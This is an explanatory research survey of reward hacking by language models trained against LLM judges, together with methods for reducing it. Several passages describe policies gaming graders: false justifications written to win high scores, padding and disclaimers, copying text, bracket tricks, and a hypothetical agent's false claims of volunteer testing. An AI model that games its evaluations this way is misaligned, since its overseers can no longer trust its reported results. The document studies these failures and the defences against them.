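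It is much harder to say how often agents will discover such flaws unaided. The small maths model produced its 14 patterns in about 0.01% of responses, and it made 76,800 attempts in a run of 300 steps. At the same rate, a run of 100 million attempts, as large as Reflection's, would contain around 11,000 such responses, far more than the 234 to 804 rewarded ones that came before each case of exploitation in the study. But responses spread so thinly might never form a habit, because other updates could undo the effect of each one before the next occurred. A capable agent will also have different habits from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including some that nobody has thought to list.

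Exposure is harder to measure for an expense form than for maths problems. The measurement requires a false-positive rate, and so a set of outputs known to be bad. A lone opening brace is a wrong answer to any maths problem, but somebody has to watch volunteers use a form to find out whether it confuses them. A developer could take a few forms on which volunteers had already failed, add the false note about testing to each, and see how often the judge's verdict changed. The developer would also need to count how often such notes appear in the policy's early attempts.

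## What stronger judges and fuller rubrics change

A developer who finds that a judge accepts false claims about volunteer testing can switch to a more capable judge. This helps if the judge is marking criteria wrongly, but not if the rubric leaves out something that matters, because a poor application can then score highly even if the judge makes no mistakes.

Suppose one criterion for the expense application is "Error messages appear next to the field they concern and explain how to fix the problem." The application shows "Invalid input" next to the field, and the judge gives full credit even though the message doesn't explain how to fix the problem. A more careful judge would avoid this marking error.

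Suppose the rubric lists a receipt upload, a category menu, a currency selector, a comments box and a help page. The agent builds all five, and the judge correctly marks each as present. The application gets full marks, but a volunteer entering a bus fare has to find the two fields she needs among a dozen. This is a rubric omission, because no criterion penalized unnecessary fields.

Both failures can occur at once, and their effects add up:

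$$\text{score} - \text{quality} = (\text{score} - \text{correct score}) + (\text{correct score} - \text{quality})$$

The correct score is what the rubric would give if the judge marked every criterion correctly. For example, a judge might give an application 0.9 when the correct score is 0.7 and the application's real quality on the same scale is 0.4. Marking errors account for 0.2 of the excess, which a perfect judge would remove, and the rubric's omissions account for the other 0.3, which would remain.

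### A weak judge and a strong one

In the Scale AI study *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. In each subject, one run took its reward from GPT-4o mini and another from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that costs much more to run.

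Three more models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as *reference judges*. Their scores did not affect the reward and were used only to check whether training improved the work. The reference judges marked the same answers against the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference in scores had to come from the marking.

On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its errors were mostly too lenient. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

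The researchers then compared the judges every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check, and calculated how many of them all three reference judges rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

For each criterion, $w$ is its weight, $N$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it, and $J$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. If the training judge newly credits the expense application for criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the reference judges all reject the one with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 3/6, or 50%.

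| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, most of the policy's late gains in training were therefore undeserved. The policy did improve at first, with its medical score from the reference judges rising from 0.25 to a peak of about 0.38. That score then slipped to 0.36 while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising. On HealthBench, which has its own physician-written rubrics, the policy's score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, whereas the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B ended at 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the reference judges, but their exploitation rates rose by about the same amount.

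A stronger judge clearly helped, though each setting had only one run. It is less clear how many real errors remained with GPT-OSS-120B, because the reference judges were not obviously better. The reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 when compared with about 3,200 human expert marks per subject, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80. These scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts passes and failures equally. Some of the criteria that the reference judges unanimously rejected may therefore have deserved credit.

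### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge newly credited a criterion and all three reference judges rejected it. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each case in a sentence, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into three kinds of mistake. The examples in the table apply these kinds of mistake to the expense application.

| Mistake | Share of cases | What it could look like in the expense application |
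|---|---|---|
| Crediting a criterion when only part of it is met | 36.0% | The error message is in the right place but doesn't explain the problem |
| Treating something implied as if it were there | 34.6% | The database has an "approved" column, so the judge assumes the treasurer has a button for approving expenses |
| Accepting something related to the criterion | 29.4% | The code is in several files, so the judge assumes the calculations are separate from the pages |

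The judges made the first mistake even though their instructions told them to give credit only if every part of a criterion was met. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges and throughout training. The researchers see this as a sign that grading against rubrics has general weaknesses, which a stronger judge reduces but doesn't eliminate. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 described every case and a smaller model from the same family sorted the descriptions, so some of the similarity could come from those two models.

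### A diagnostic without a second judge

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they calculated how likely the policy was to write those same answers with the rubric in its instructions and without it:

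$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is an answer's average log-probability per token. The researchers call $\Delta$ the *self-internalization gap*. If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is ln 0.45 − ln 0.60, or about −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.55, the gap shrinks to about −0.09. A gap near zero means the policy writes much the same answers whether or not it sees the rubric.

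This is useful because the policy answers well when it can see the rubric. Even before training, the reference judges gave its medical answers 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. A shrinking gap therefore suggests that its answers without the rubric are improving.

In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the reference judges' scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. When GPT-4o mini was the training judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, while GPT-4o mini's own score rose until the end or nearly the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. The benefit was small, though, because the reference judges' scores fell only slightly after their peak. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the training judge's highest score would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points out of 100 on the reference judges' scale,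 compared with at most 0.13 for stopping at the smallest gap.

The diagnostic also can't detect rubric omissions, since it measures how close the policy's answers are to those it would write with the rubric in view. In the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, this gap kept shrinking to the end, even as the answers got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover.

### Correct marks and worse answers

To look for omissions, the researchers had the three reference judges compare the trained model with the original both with and without the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

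The rubric-free judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers averaged 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the added length to the rubrics. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it satisfied of those about errors or unwanted content fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The model improved most at including safety disclaimers,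 which it can add to almost any answer.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. The main reason seems to be that they made more claims overall, since answers that met more of the inclusion criteria did not have a noticeably higher error rate.

A rubric for the expense application could easily have the same imbalance, because the features a good form should have are much easier to list than everything that could make it confusing. If the added criteria all call for more features, a fuller rubric gives the agent more reasons to clutter the form.

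The size of the reversal depends partly on how the researchers set up the rubric-free comparison. They told the judges to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes what the trained model had learned to do. No human readers compared the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues also acknowledge that their explanation rests only on a correlation, because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

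The stronger judge reduced this problem too. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 2.3 with GPT-4o mini. In science, it fell by 0.3 with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.7 with GPT-4o mini. This may be because a stricter judge gives less credit for padding. The medical answers grew to 2.8 times their original length with GPT-OSS-120B and 4.1 times with GPT-4o mini.

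*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) provides better evidence that balance matters. It trains a customer-support agent with a reward based on the individual claims in a reply. When the reward counted only coverage, meaning how many of the verified claims in a human operator's reply the agent included, the agent ended with a hallucination rate of 76.7%. The paper's preferred reward also counts precision, the share of the agent's claims that the evidence supports. The final agent trained with this reward hallucinated in 8.6% of its text answers, the lowest rate of the methods compared. It also answered the largest share of requests in text (88.9%), so it had not become accurate simply by saying less.

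Training on rubrics can also improve abilities that the rubrics don't list. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way improved on new rubric tasks and on external reasoning benchmarks.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge can also become stronger by writing out its thinking before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, compared these *reasoning judges* with judges that give a score immediately.

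The reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two training judges in the Scale study. It gave about 164,000 answers to general requests a score from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. The smaller models that served as reasoning judges first learned to imitate its written reasoning as well, and were then trained further with GRPO. Each small judge provided the only reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in runs of up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

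Training with the non-reasoning judges always led to severe reward hacking. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then collapsed. A larger judge only delayed the collapse, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

Policies also collapsed when trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge using rubrics. The reference judge wrote a rubric for each request, which raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

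The reasoning judges appeared to solve the problem. The policies' scores from the reference judge rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly. Agreement between the judges would not have predicted this outcome, because the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had an agreement of 85.9, lower than that of the 14-billion-parameter judge that led to collapse.

One of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers. That put it between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%), both far larger and more capable models.

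The researchers read about 100 of the policy's outputs and found that it was writing false reasons for the judge to give it a high score instead of doing what users had asked. The policy learned this approach by training on the small judge's scores, but the approach also deceived the reference judge and GPT-4.1.

The judge's instructions already contained rules against such manipulation, because Liu and colleagues had seen it in earlier trials. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the reference judge still gave it high scores. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs learned a similar kind of deception. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to o3 on both.

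Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without having them imitate the reference judge's reasoning. Policies trained with these judges collapsed in the same way as those trained with non-reasoning judges. The researchers conclude that training a good reasoning judge requires access to the reference judge's reasoning. But imitation may also have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses. A policy that learned to deceive the small judge would then naturally deceive the large one too. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the Llama policy only appeared to succeed because the reference judge didn't detect its failure.

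### Checking one judge with another

These results make agreement between judges weaker evidence than disagreement. If a training judge's score rises while a reference judge's score falls, something has probably gone wrong, as it did in the Scale runs with GPT-4o mini. If both scores rise, the work may have improved, or the policy may have found something that both judges overrate. The CHERRL experiments had already produced a mild case of this overrating, when a model that had learned to praise itself gained on Arena-Hard.

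Judges with less in common should be harder to fool all at once. The judges in the Meta and Yale study were closely related, since the small ones had learned from GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as that model. Scale's three reference judges come from three companies, which seems a better design. But all three are language models that grade by reading text, so a policy could still find something that fools them all.

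Reading 100 outputs is slow by the standards of a training run, but it exposed a problem that 1,000 automatic evaluations had missed. Somebody could similarly check the expense application by opening the form and trying to enter a bus fare. An agent's report of successful volunteer trials might persuade several judges even if the form were still hard to use.

A policy may also learn little of what a stronger judge knows. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained small models on factual questions that they could answer or decline. The judge's systematic errors about a type of question carried over to new questions, but its knowledge hardly did. With Claude Sonnet as the judge, the trained models did only 0.3 points better on average than untrained models that declined equally often and decided when to decline based on agreement among 32 of their own answers. *Beam Model Technical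 Report* similarly reports that Reflection's training on factual questions led to fewer wrong answers rather than more right ones.

For the expense application, even a judge that could recognize a form volunteers understand might help little if the policy never produced one.

### Copying as a way to be accurate

Some rubric omissions are hard to fix because each added criterion creates a new shortcut. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies models that answer questions from a set of documents and are rewarded for statements the documents support. A sentence copied from a document is nearly always supported. When the researchers sampled eight answers per question, answers that copied more earned more reward for every model and dataset. The judge may mark every sentence correctly and still reward a model for pasting text instead of answering the question.

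GRPO makes this worse because it gives the whole answer one advantage. Among sentences whose probability the update would change, it would make 72.0% of copied sentences more likely, compared with 75.5% of supported sentences the model wrote itself. It would even make 58.8% of vacuous sentences more likely, because they appeared in answers that scored well.

The researchers tried two common defences. A penalty for drifting from the starting model kept copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier, and the model refused more questions. A penalty for copying reduced it, but the vacuous share of the output rose to 67.4% and the model declined 64.5% of the questions, which also avoids unsupported statements.

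The help page in the expense application could go wrong in the same way. If the rubric requires every statement on the page to match the charity's expenses policy, the agent can paste in the whole policy. The judge would correctly mark the criterion as met, but a volunteer would still have to read ten pages to find out whether she needs a receipt for a bus fare.

### What coding agents and developers' models show

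There is little direct evidence from coding agents trained against judges. Shum and colleagues measured success by tests, and Reflection's judge could only withdraw rewards that attempts had earned from tests. Neither project trained an agent on a judge's opinion of whether people could use or extend the software it wrote.

*SpecBench* (2026) studies reward hacking by coding agents that build systems of 1,500 to 110,000 lines, but it does not train them against a judge. It cites a more encouraging result from EvilGenie, a benchmark in which agents can tamper with tests. LLM judges detected reward hacking there better than hidden tests did. But catching an agent that edits a test file is easier than rating a form, because the evidence is in the code.

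Developers' own reports give some evidence from outside controlled experiments. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes an unreleased branch that was trained against a judge. The branch improved in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but it lost 24 to 38 points of F1 on questions that require a short extract from a text. F1 here measures how closely the words of an answer match the expected extract. The correct extract appeared about as often as before, so the model had probably surrounded it with extra text that the judge scored highly.

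The judge in that project never saw the model's hidden reasoning. When the developer rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero. The judge's score still improved, so nobody could have told from the score alone that the model had stopped reasoning.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a faulty reward that affected released models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned them nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same tasks.

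OpenAI had applied this reward only to training with the Nerdy personality, but during training the words became more common without that personality too, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the outputs then went into the training data for later models, which strengthened the tendency. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees who tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress these mentions.

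OpenAI doesn't say whether an LLM judge or some other kind of model computed the reward, but the case shows that a small preference in a reward can spread beyond the tasks it was meant for and persist in later models. It was unusually easy to investigate because anyone can search for the word "goblin". If a reward slightly favoured code with an unnecessary layer of functions, nobody could find the habit with a word search, and the charity's next developer might simply think the application was hard to change.

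## Training methods that reduce judge exploitation

OpenAI traced the goblin habit to a faulty reward only after it had reached users. A developer who expects a judge to have such flaws can try to limit the damage during training. The available methods change how the policy learns from the judge's scores, which criteria count towards those scores, or the judge itself.

### Drift penalties

The most common safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It keeps the policy's outputs close to the ordinary ones that developers usually test a judge on, where the judge's scores should be most reliable.

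Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how much this protection helps. They trained two small Qwen models on grade-school maths problems, using a program to check the answers in some runs and a small judge model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in others. The judge received the problem, the correct answer and the trained model's response, including its reasoning, and scored the response's correctness from 1 to 5.

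Without any safeguard, the smaller policy's score from the judge rose sharply, while its accuracy on new problems peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give wrong answers high scores even though it had been given the correct answer.

| Accuracy on new problems | 0.5B model, checker | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, checker | 1.5B model, judge |
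|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No safeguard | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| Drift penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The drift penalty kept the larger model from ending up far worse than it started. It did little for the smaller model, whose gain of 3.5 points was about as large as the variation between runs. With the reliable checker, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points. It also failed to prevent collapse in the Meta and Yale study of reasoning judges. The penalty therefore seems worth using when the judge is weak, but developers can't rely on it alone.

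### Gradient regularization

The last row of the table shows the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose instead. A gradient describes how the expected reward would change if training slightly altered each of the policy's weights, and its size measures how steep that change is. The researchers argue that a policy exploiting a judge often sits on a narrow peak. For example, a particular arrangement of brackets earns a high score that a slightly different arrangement would lose. A good answer should keep most of its score when the wording changes a little.

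Their training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for steepness from the expected reward:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_{\phi} J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights, $J$ is the expected reward with those weights, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the training procedure calculates the usual gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and calculates the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows the direction in which the slope gets steeper, and the procedure adjusts the update away from that direction. In one set of experiments, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

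Gradient regularization beat the drift penalty in every column of the table. The gradient also grew when the unprotected policy began to exploit the judge, so its size could serve as a warning sign. The method reduced the damage from a bad judge, but both models still did worse with the judge and this safeguard than with the checker and no safeguard.

*Reference resets* provide some support for the explanation. In this version of the drift penalty, the training procedure periodically replaces the frozen starting model with the current policy. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, and as the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. In summarizing Reddit posts, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the ordinary penalty did not produce the same gain.

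Gradient regularization may not help if the judge is wrong about a wide range of similar outputs. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could then even encourage reward hacking, although they did not observe this. The expense form with a dozen fields could be such a case, because if the rubric rewards each added feature, the form keeps its high score however the agent words the labels or arranges the fields. Rubric omissions may often cause such broad errors, because exploiting them doesn't depend on confusing the judge with an exact phrase.

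### Early stopping

A developer can also stop training before the exploitation does much harm. A reference judge scores the policy's work at regular intervals, and the developer keeps the version of the policy with the highest reference score, even if the training judge gives a later version a higher score.

In *Rubric Dropout*, a paper from Scale AI, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to 1,000 separate questions. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. Meanwhile, the training judge's score on the same questions rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

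Stopping at the peak would have avoided both declines. The reference judge costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, but this approach is still affordable because the reference judge doesn't have to score every attempt. The policy also has little opportunity to exploit the reference judge, because that judge's scores are used only to choose among about 30 saved versions, never to update the policy.

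The main weakness of early stopping is that it requires a reference judge that can detect the problem. In the Meta and Yale study, the reference judge's score kept rising as the policy learned to deceive it, so a developer relying on early stopping would have kept training. Stopping also ends useful learning. If the agent has begun to write false notes about volunteer testing but is still getting better at separating calculations from pages, stopping training to prevent more false notes also ends that improvement.

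### Rubric dropout

Rubric dropout is meant to let training continue for longer. It takes its name from a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend too much on any one part. Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to the criteria in a rubric:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to one question.
2. The procedure randomly chooses a share of the question's criteria to drop, such as 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three.
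3. The judge marks every criterion for every answer as usual.
4. The reward for each answer is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that it meets. All 16 answers use the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable.
5. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages and updates the policy.
6. The next time the question comes up, the procedure draws a new selection. Evaluations always use the full rubric.

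With $m_k$ equal to 1 if the procedure keeps criterion $k$ and 0 if it drops it, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ and $s_k$ are the criterion's weight and mark, as in the ordinary rubric formula. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, and Scale Labs describes it as a "one-line fix".

Suppose that seven of eight expense applications get identical marks, and the eighth gets credit for one more criterion because a false note convinced the judge that volunteers manage without help. With the full rubric, the eighth receives an advantage of 2.47 every time. If training drops half the criteria at random, that criterion is missing about half the time, and the eighth application then has no advantage because all eight score the same. An application that beats the others on five criteria would lose its whole lead only about 3% of the time.

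The mathematics behind this is less reassuring. Let $u_i$ be attempt $i$'s lead over the group's average in weighted marks, and $\delta_{k,i}$ its lead on criterion $k$. If training drops each criterion with probability $f$, the lead that remains has this mean and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u_i] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

If one attempt leads by 6 points on one criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria, dropping half the criteria leaves both with an average lead of 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and only about 1.2 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a single trick noisier than the reward for broad improvement, but no smaller on average. Since noise tends to average out over many groups, this suggests that dropout should slow exploitation rather than prevent it. Yang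 and colleagues treat the calculation as an intuition, not an established explanation.

Their results for the 8-billion-parameter model show a modest benefit in medicine and a larger one in science. The figures are averages over steps 400 to 600. A wrongly credited criterion is one that the training judge accepted but the reference judge rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, reference score | Medicine, wrongly credited | Science, reference score | Science, wrongly credited |
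|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Without dropout, the policy's answers late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science they all reached the length limit. The policies trained with dropout kept more variety in their answers and did better on criteria that required substance, such as comparing findings or explaining their limitations.

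However, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were close, at 31.5% and 31.2% in medicine and 69.8% and 67.5% in science, so a developer who already stops early would gain little. The method is more useful to someone who can't check often enough to find the peak, or who wants to train past it for other reasons.

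Some evidence suggests that dropout does more than delay the decline. Its advantage lasted through two passes over the training data. In the second pass, the dropout policy also had a higher reference score than the ordinary one in nearly every comparison at equal rates of wrongly credited criteria. But nearly all of these comparisons rest on one run per setting. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

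Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement. One medical rubric had three criteria about the age after which a child's elbow injury becomes rare. If training drops each criterion independently with 50% probability, it removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole. This *block dropout* raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and three model sizes.

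Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. If every criterion for the expense form rewards adding another feature, a random half of the criteria will too. RIFL, a method that Yang and colleagues cite, addresses this more directly by adding criteria that penalize known faults, though someone has to write them. *Chasing the Tail* recommends writing rubrics that distinguish among very good answers, and reports that rewards based on such rubrics substantially reduce overoptimization.

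### Several judges and retrained judges

Using several judges from different model families should reduce how often a policy is rewarded for tricking them, if the judges make different mistakes. For example, three judges might each accept the false note about volunteer testing 60% of the time. If their errors are independent and the reward requires all three to agree, the note succeeds only 21.6% of the time. In the earlier example with 256 attempts per step, its exposure would fall from 3.1 to about 1.1. If all three judges are fooled by the same notes, the exposure stays at 3.1 and the developer pays for three judges instead of one.

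Requiring all three judges to agree also means rejecting more good work. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of good applications, independently of the others, only 72.9% of good applications pass. Averaging the scores avoids this, but then a trick that fools one judge still earns part of the reward.

Much of the evidence for this remedy comes from studies of ensembles of learned preference models. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

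A developer can instead keep one judge and retrain it on the exploits that appear during training. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, this worked well against answers with no content. But the policy may already have learned a second exploit, as it had when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first. The developer therefore has to repeat the process, and each round needs someone who can recognize bad work that the judge accepted.

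### A critic that looks for the likeliest fault

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this search for faults. A language model called the *critic* reads each of the policy's outputs and proposes one specific way it probably fails. For a program, this might be a test with an empty input. A separate *validator* then checks whether the output really fails. If it does, the critic gets the reward; otherwise, the policy does. Direct preference optimization trains both models, so the critic can adapt as the policy changes.

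The reasoning is that a program is correct only if it passes every relevant test, which means it must pass even the test it is most likely to fail. The training objective is therefore

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)]$$

where $R$ is 1 if output $a$ for request $s$ satisfies the critic's criterion $c$, and 0 otherwise. A perfect critic would make it unnecessary to list all the tests in advance.

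Wu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter coding models this way and scored them on the tests in several programming benchmarks. The models averaged 53.2% and 56.6%, compared with 52.3% and 55.9% when trained on a fixed set of tests, and 49.1% and 55.3% when trained on a learned reward model. The lead over fixed tests is small, but training with the critic used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000 and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

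The critic has to keep learning to stay good at finding errors. When it was frozen, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the share for the learning critic stayed above 39%. The effect on the finished policy was less clear. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the policy scored 93.3% with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

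The validator was essential. In a separate experiment with short biographies, the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones. After training, the share of correct facts was 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. With the working validator, it was 81.7%.

A critic might well propose a test that the charity's tester missed, such as deleting an expense while the treasurer is approving it. A program could run that test if somebody had decided what should happen. The critic might also flag "cost centre" as a field label that volunteers may not understand, but the only available way to check this may be another judge, whose errors the policy could also exploit.

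### Agents and evaluators that improve together

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) improves agents and their evaluators together. It searches for better versions of the code around a model, such as its instructions, tools and workflow, without training the model's weights.

Each version in the search contains an agent that does the work and an evaluator that grades it. Another agent edits a version's code to create new ones. For a set period, one evaluator stays fixed and scores all the working agents. When the period ends, the search compares that evaluator with its challengers and may replace it. If it does, it erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

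What connects all this to real quality is the *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with labels from people or tests. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor, so it can't win by being generous to the agents. The search also takes account of how much evidence it has. It ranks each candidate by a low estimate of its success rate, the 5th percentile of

$$\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

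where $S$ and $F$ are its numbers of right and wrong verdicts. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64, while one that is right on 85 of 100 gets about 0.78 and ranks higher.

On DeepSWE, tests scored the coding agents directly, and the evolving evaluator added a code review. Its anchor was a set of previously accepted or rejected patches. The best agent solved 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluation and 68.8% for the same model, GPT-6 Astra, without search. This is the strongest result on realistic software among these remedies, but it comes from one search of each kind. Also, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared, so part of the gain may have come from improvements to that shared code rather than from better grading.

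The anchor protects only against mistakes that it contains. An evaluator could improve on a hundred old expense forms and still accept a new kind of confusing form. To cover such cases, Iacob and colleagues also collected outputs that a replaced evaluator had accepted, and rewarded later evaluators for rejecting them. In their experiment on scientific papers, the evaluator from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The new evaluator accepted both at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. However, nobody had checked that the collected papers were bad, so the new evaluator may partly have learned to reject AI-written papers regardless of quality.

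### How the remedies compare

The table covers the experiments described above. A dash means that the evidence concerns preference models and not LLM judges.

| Remedy | What it needs | Tested on software? | Success measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty | A frozen copy of the starting model | No (maths, general requests) | Answer checker, other models |
| Gradient regularization | A second gradient calculation per update | No (maths, summaries, general requests) | Answer checker, other models |
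| Early stopping | A reference judge | No (medicine, science) | Another judge |
| Rubric dropout | A rubric with many criteria | No (medicine, science) | Another judge |
| Several judges | Judges with different errors | No | – |
| Retraining on exploits | Outputs known to be bad | No (maths, general reasoning) | Answers known to be wrong |
| RLAC | A validator for the critic's claims | Yes (short programs) | Tests |
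| Red Queen Gödel Machine | A set of reliable labels | Yes (coding tasks) | Tests for code, other judges for papers and proofs |

None of these experiments measured success by asking people to use the resulting software. Human labels helped measure some of the Red Queen evaluators, but they didn't measure how useful the agents' papers and proofs were to readers.

Tests can miss qualities that matter, but a policy that has learned to persuade a judge can't pass an answer checker by the same means. That is why the maths experiment could expose the fall to 1.9%. A second judge offers less protection because it may share the first one's weaknesses. When Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularization on general requests, for example, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and decided the winners afterwards.

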